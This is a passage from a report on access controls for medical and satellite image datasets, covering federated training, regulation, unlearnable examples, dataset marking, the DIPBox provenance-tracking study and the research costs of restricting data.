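The system uses ridge regression, a simple statistical model that suits this arrangement because sites can share totals instead of patients' data. Suppose that *X*ₖ is a table of measurements from the patients at site *k*, and *y*ₖ is the outcome for each patient. A coordinator can find the model's weights *β* for all the sites together with

*β* = (Σ *X*ₖᵀ*X*ₖ + *λI*)⁻¹ Σ *X*ₖᵀ*y*ₖ

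where *λ* keeps the weights from growing too large and *I* is the identity matrix. For ten measurements, each site needs to send only a 10-by-10 table and a list of ten numbers, whether it has 50 patients or 5,000. The answer is the same as if all the patients' data were in one place.

Decentralised training is harder for the image models in earlier sections because a deep network needs far more computation and many rounds of communication. Even when images stay in place, an insider can alter the scans at one hospital. That hospital will then send altered totals, and researchers elsewhere will have no images to inspect, so someone at each site must screen the data.

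The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, aims to widen research access to health data while protecting privacy. It will make secure environments a normal route to this data. National bodies will issue permits, and approved users will only be able to export results that contain no personal data. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. They could make unofficial copies rarer, since users will have no image files to upload.

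Data can still leak from a secure environment through the results researchers export. A trained model's parameters may retain details of individual scans, and an attacker who obtains the parameters can compute adversarial examples directly. Staff who approve exports would need to examine models more carefully than tables of averages.

### Limits on satellite images

Satellite images raise different concerns, since governments mainly worry about what they reveal about military sites. Commercial suppliers also restrict copying through licences, usually to protect sales. A dataset maker who buys detailed images may therefore be allowed to train a model on them but not to publish the images, which is one reason so many open datasets use Sentinel-2.

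American companies need a government licence to operate imaging satellites. Under rules from 2020, the licence conditions depend partly on whether similar images are available from foreign sources. The government can order operators of more capable systems to temporarily stop collecting or distributing certain images.

Since 1997, US law has also barred American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from foreign companies. The government set the limit at two metres per pixel until 2020, then changed it to 0.4 metres. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about two pixels by one at the old limit, and about eleven by five at the new one. A model could hardly learn to recognise cars from the coarser images, but an attacker could still train a surrogate on detailed images of cars in another country.

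Access can also change suddenly. In March 2025, the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through one of its programmes. This was a foreign policy decision, not a measure against dataset misuse.

Delays and temporary bans do little against the attacks in this report. An attacker can train on images that are several years old, so waiting two weeks for new ones loses them almost nothing. Restrictions can even help a forger, because they leave journalists with fewer independent pictures to compare with a fake.

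### Making images useless for training

Instead of restricting access, a publisher can alter images so that people can still look at them but models learn little from them. The best-known method, which dates from 2021, produces "unlearnable examples". It uses the same machinery as an adversarial example but pushes the loss down instead of up:

min over *θ* of Σ min over *δ*ᵢ of *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), with ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ ≤ *ε*

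Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and *δ*ᵢ is the small change to image *i*. The publisher's program alternates between training a model and adjusting these changes to make the training images easier to classify.

For example, the program might add one faint pattern to every X-ray labelled "pneumonia" and another to every X-ray labelled "no finding". A model trained on these X-rays can reach a very low loss by learning the patterns instead of what pneumonia looks like. A model that does this fails on ordinary X-rays, which have neither pattern.

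A publisher can poison its own dataset by altering the images before release. Unlike a backdoor attacker, the publisher alters nearly all of the images and wants models trained on them to fail.

The need to alter nearly every image is a serious weakness. If a fifth of a dataset remains clean, a developer can train on that fifth. Protecting ChestX-ray14 now would achieve very little, because anyone can find the original images elsewhere. A hospital releasing scans for the first time would be in a better position, provided nobody leaked the originals.

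A determined developer can also remove much of the protection. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains on images altered to raise the loss, makes a model rely less on faint patterns, and heavy compression can remove some of these patterns. Once the images are public, the publisher can't strengthen the protection in existing copies, so a removal method discovered five years later would work on all of them.

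Protected images are also a poor basis for open research. Scientists could look at them but not train a useful model or reliably measure fine texture. The publisher could give clean versions to approved users, but would then be running a vetted-access system in which the public sees only the altered images. If someone merged the protected images into a larger collection without noticing, the images would damage a model unrelated to the original dispute.

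### Marking a dataset

Dataset marks, which come in several designs, give the owner a way to tell later whether a model has trained on the images, but they do not stop anyone from training on them.

**Backdoor marks.** The owner adds a trigger to some of the images, then tests a suspect model on images containing the trigger to see whether its outputs change as expected. The owner needs only the model's outputs, but the method leaves a backdoor in every model trained on the data. This makes it a poor choice for medical datasets, because anyone who discovered the trigger could use it to make a diagnostic model fail.

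A method called radioactive data marks images by slightly shifting the features of each class in a secret random direction. Training on the marked images tends to turn the model's parameters for that class towards the same direction. With 512 features, the cosine similarity between the secret direction and the parameters of a model that never saw the marked images would typically be about 1/√512, or 0.044, above or below zero. A value of 0.2 is about 4.5 times that, and one at least that high would occur by chance only about three times in a million.

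**Paired marks.** A 2024 data-use auditing method creates two slightly different versions of each image, publishes one at random and keeps the other secret. The owner then tests which version the suspect model seems to recognise better. A model trained on neither should recognise the published version better about half the time. If the suspect model did so for 65 of 100 images, the probability of a result at least that high by chance would be less than 0.2%.

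Feature marks and paired marks don't need to change a model's answers, so they are safer for medical data. All three must be in place before release. None would reveal that someone else had poisoned the dataset.

### Tracking a dataset after someone regenerates it

Someone may try to hide a dataset's origin by regenerating it. *DIPBox* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an owner can still recognise a dataset after someone has edited every image, mixed some of the images with others, or trained a generator on the originals and released only its output.

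The researchers first looked for copying among brain tumour datasets on Hugging Face. In a sample of eight, one dataset, whose licence forbids commercial use and altered versions, overlapped with four others at rates of 49% to 100%. Its owner uploaded it after the others, so it may contain images copied from them, although the paper's introduction suggests that others had repackaged it. Matching images can show that two datasets share material, but not who copied from whom.

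DIPBox requires no mark in the images, so it can be used on datasets that are already public. It combines four measurements:

- **Output distance** compares the suspect model's answers with those of the owner's model. It uses 1,000 images that the owner's model finds difficult, since models that never trained on them are more likely to disagree.
- **Gradient distance** compares how strongly those images would change each model's parameters in further training. A model usually has smaller gradients for images it has already learned. This test requires the suspect model's parameters.
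- **Sample distance** counts near-identical images in samples from the two datasets.
- **Distribution distance** passes samples from both datasets through 1,000 small random networks and compares the average outputs. It can detect that two datasets have the same overall character even if they share no images.

For comparison, the team ran older methods on regenerated versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, and FairFace, a set of faces. The table adds the results for the two datasets together.

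| Method | Edited images | Mixed datasets | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | 1 of 40 | 2 of 17 | 0 of 20 |
| Untargeted backdoor mark | 4 of 40 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 20 |
| RAI², which compares models' answers | 24 of 40 | 12 of 17 | 0 of 20 |
| Data-use audit (paired marks) | 33 of 40 | 15 of 17 | 0 of 20 |
| DIPBox | 40 of 40 | 17 of 17 | 20 of 20 |

Generated images defeated every older method in the comparison, and they can be good substitutes for the originals. With the better generator for each dataset, models trained only on generated images kept 95.6% of the original model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on FairFace.

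DIPBox's perfect score depends on the auditor having access to part of the suspect dataset as well as the suspect model. The older methods in the table examine only the model. Access to the data was essential for generated images, because DIPBox's tests on models could fail. An owner who suspects a company's private model but can't see its training data would therefore have no reliable test for this kind of copying.

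The table also reports successful detections but not false alarms. For each protected dataset, the team chose three similar but independent datasets and set the cut-offs below the closest of them. Those three therefore could not produce a false alarm in the same measurements, so they provide little evidence of how often other independent datasets would.

The gap between generated copies and independent datasets can be narrow. For CIFAR-10, the copies had distribution distances of up to 1.47, the cut-off was 1.49, and the closest independent dataset scored 1.65. That dataset came from ImageNet, whose makers had collected photographs in a similar way. Chest X-rays from two hospitals might be even more alike, so DIPBox could wrongly flag a hospital's own images as copies. Dong and colleagues designed the system for data from exclusive or scarce sources, where a close match is less likely to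 be a coincidence. Their regeneration tests used no medical images and no images larger than 128 by 128 pixels.

The team also tried to evade its own system. Training a model to score differently on the tests worked only at a considerable cost in accuracy, but two simpler methods did better on FairFace:

- **Removing difficult images.** After the team removed the hardest 20% of the images, DIPBox still recognised the resulting model, which kept 85.7% of the original accuracy. After they removed 30%, the tests on models classed it as independent, and it kept 84.2%. Avoiding detection therefore cost only another 1.5 points, though a real copier would not know how much to remove.
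- **Choosing what the auditor sees.** A seller could offer a preview containing only difficult generated images, or only one class. DIPBox then judged the dataset independent. The full dataset was unchanged, so the seller lost no quality, though an unrepresentative preview might put off buyers.

Tracking can therefore still work after images are regenerated, if the auditor receives a fair sample of the suspect dataset. A platform such as Hugging Face could provide that sample because it holds the files. Tracking could help a publisher find copies during a recall, but it would not find the poisoned images, because a copy with 250 altered scans would closely resemble the clean original.

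### Which controls help against which attacks

The assessments in the table are based on how each control works, because nobody appears to have tested most of these combinations. "Altered copies" covers poisoned versions that someone uploads elsewhere. "Insiders" are people who alter images before the official release.

| Control | Altered copies | Insiders | Surrogate models | Forged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
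| Registration | Helps warn users | No help | Very little | Very little |
| Vetting and an agreement | Some help, but copies leak | No help | Deters some attackers | Deters some forgers |
| Secure environment | Strong, as users hold no files to re-upload | No help, and outsiders cannot check | Strong for those images | Strong for those images |
| Blocking certain countries | Very little | No help | Some help against attackers there | Some help against forgers there |
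| Limits on satellite images | No help | No help | Some help where fine detail matters | May make fakes harder to expose |
| Unlearnable images | No help | No help | Some help until someone removes the changes | Uncertain |
| Dataset marks | No help | No help | Evidence afterwards, with access to the model | Evidence afterwards, if the mark survives |
| DIPBox | Helps find copies | No help | Evidence afterwards, with access to the model | Uncertain |

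None of these controls stops an insider, so a hospital still needs checks within its own archive.

Even the strong entries for surrogate models have an exception, since an attacker can sometimes use ordinary photographs instead, as Minagi and colleagues did.

The sensible choice depends on which attack most worries the publisher. Against poisoning, an open dataset with signed files and fixed versions may be safer than a closed one without them, because users can check their copies and outsiders can look for faults. Restricting access helps more clearly against surrogate models and forgery, but only for images that have not already spread.

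CSET, the Georgetown centre that published *Poison in the Well*, recommended evaluating the most important shared resources for security and offering them from a trusted source, while preserving the culture of sharing. This would address altered copies without requiring publishers to close their datasets, although the evaluation would face the same difficulties as any other screening.

### How medical papers describe their safeguards

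NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The answers in three medical papers differed greatly, though these papers are not a representative sample.

In *Elicit and Enhance*, Mu, Huang and colleagues (2025) answered "NA", meaning the question did not apply. They explained that they had trained their models on public CT datasets, so the work posed "no risk of misuse". But attackers can use public images as easily as researchers can. The explanation also fits the paper poorly, since its training data consisted of medical exam questions and cases covering 12 types of imaging.

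Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) also answered "N/A" in *CheXpercept* but then described a safeguard. Their test questions use chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, and they planned to restrict access to users with a PhysioNet licence. Under the checklist's guidelines, "N/A" means a paper poses no such risk, so "Yes" would have been the more natural answer.

*MedVista3D* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025) answered "Yes". The team had used only public scans without patients' identities, and planned to release the model under a research licence that prohibited clinical use without regulatory approval. These measures address privacy and premature use in hospitals, but a licence would not stop an attacker from using the model's parameters to compute adversarial examples.

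None of the three answers mentions poisoning or surrogate models, partly because the question concerns misuse of what the authors release. Authors can answer it fully without checking whether anyone altered the images they trained on. A separate question about where they obtained each dataset, and whether they compared the files with the publisher's hashes, would be easy to answer and more useful against poisoning.

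### What closing a dataset costs

Access restrictions make it harder for other scientists to repeat a study. One collection on Hugging Face omits the images from several restricted datasets, including sets of head CT scans and children's chest X-rays, so anyone who wants the full collection must obtain each missing part separately. PhysioNet also does not allow papers to print individual MIMIC images without the patient's explicit consent, so readers without access cannot see the examples behind a claim.

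Limiting access can also delay or prevent research. In June 2026, PhysioNet warned of significant delays in reviewing applications because of staffing changes. The temporary loss of the head-and-neck images from The Cancer Imaging Archive could have stopped a study. Researchers in the six restricted countries may have no legal way to repeat work on some datasets.

Open collections have supported a great deal of research. The National Cancer Institute's *Powering Cancer Research* reports that The Cancer Imaging Archive has published 287 datasets and that its data has supported more than 3,400 publications. No one can say how many of those studies would have gone ahead under stricter rules, but a long application is more likely to deter a student testing an idea than an established laboratory.

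Smaller institutions also have fewer people to handle the requirements. Stony Brook University's *Working with NIH Controlled-Access Data* describes a research security office that helps scientists identify the rules and coordinates with the university's computing departments. A small college or rural hospital may have neither such an office nor computers that meet the security standards. A shared secure environment could reduce this burden if its operator kept computing fees low.

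According to NIH, repositories that cannot meet the security requirements may move their controlled data to one that can. Keeping the data in fewer, better-protected repositories should make theft harder, but an insider at one of them could then reach more datasets.

Access limits may harm independent audits most. Kirchhoff and colleagues found tens of thousands of duplicated scans because they could download and compare hundreds of datasets. If every dataset had required a separate agreement, a few refusals could have hidden important overlaps. Publishers can reduce this harm by releasing hashes and processing records even when they withhold the images, and by letting outside auditors work in a secure environment. An auditor who can see only part of a dataset should choose that part at random, because the preview tests on DIPBox showed that a sample chosen by the owner can easily mislead.
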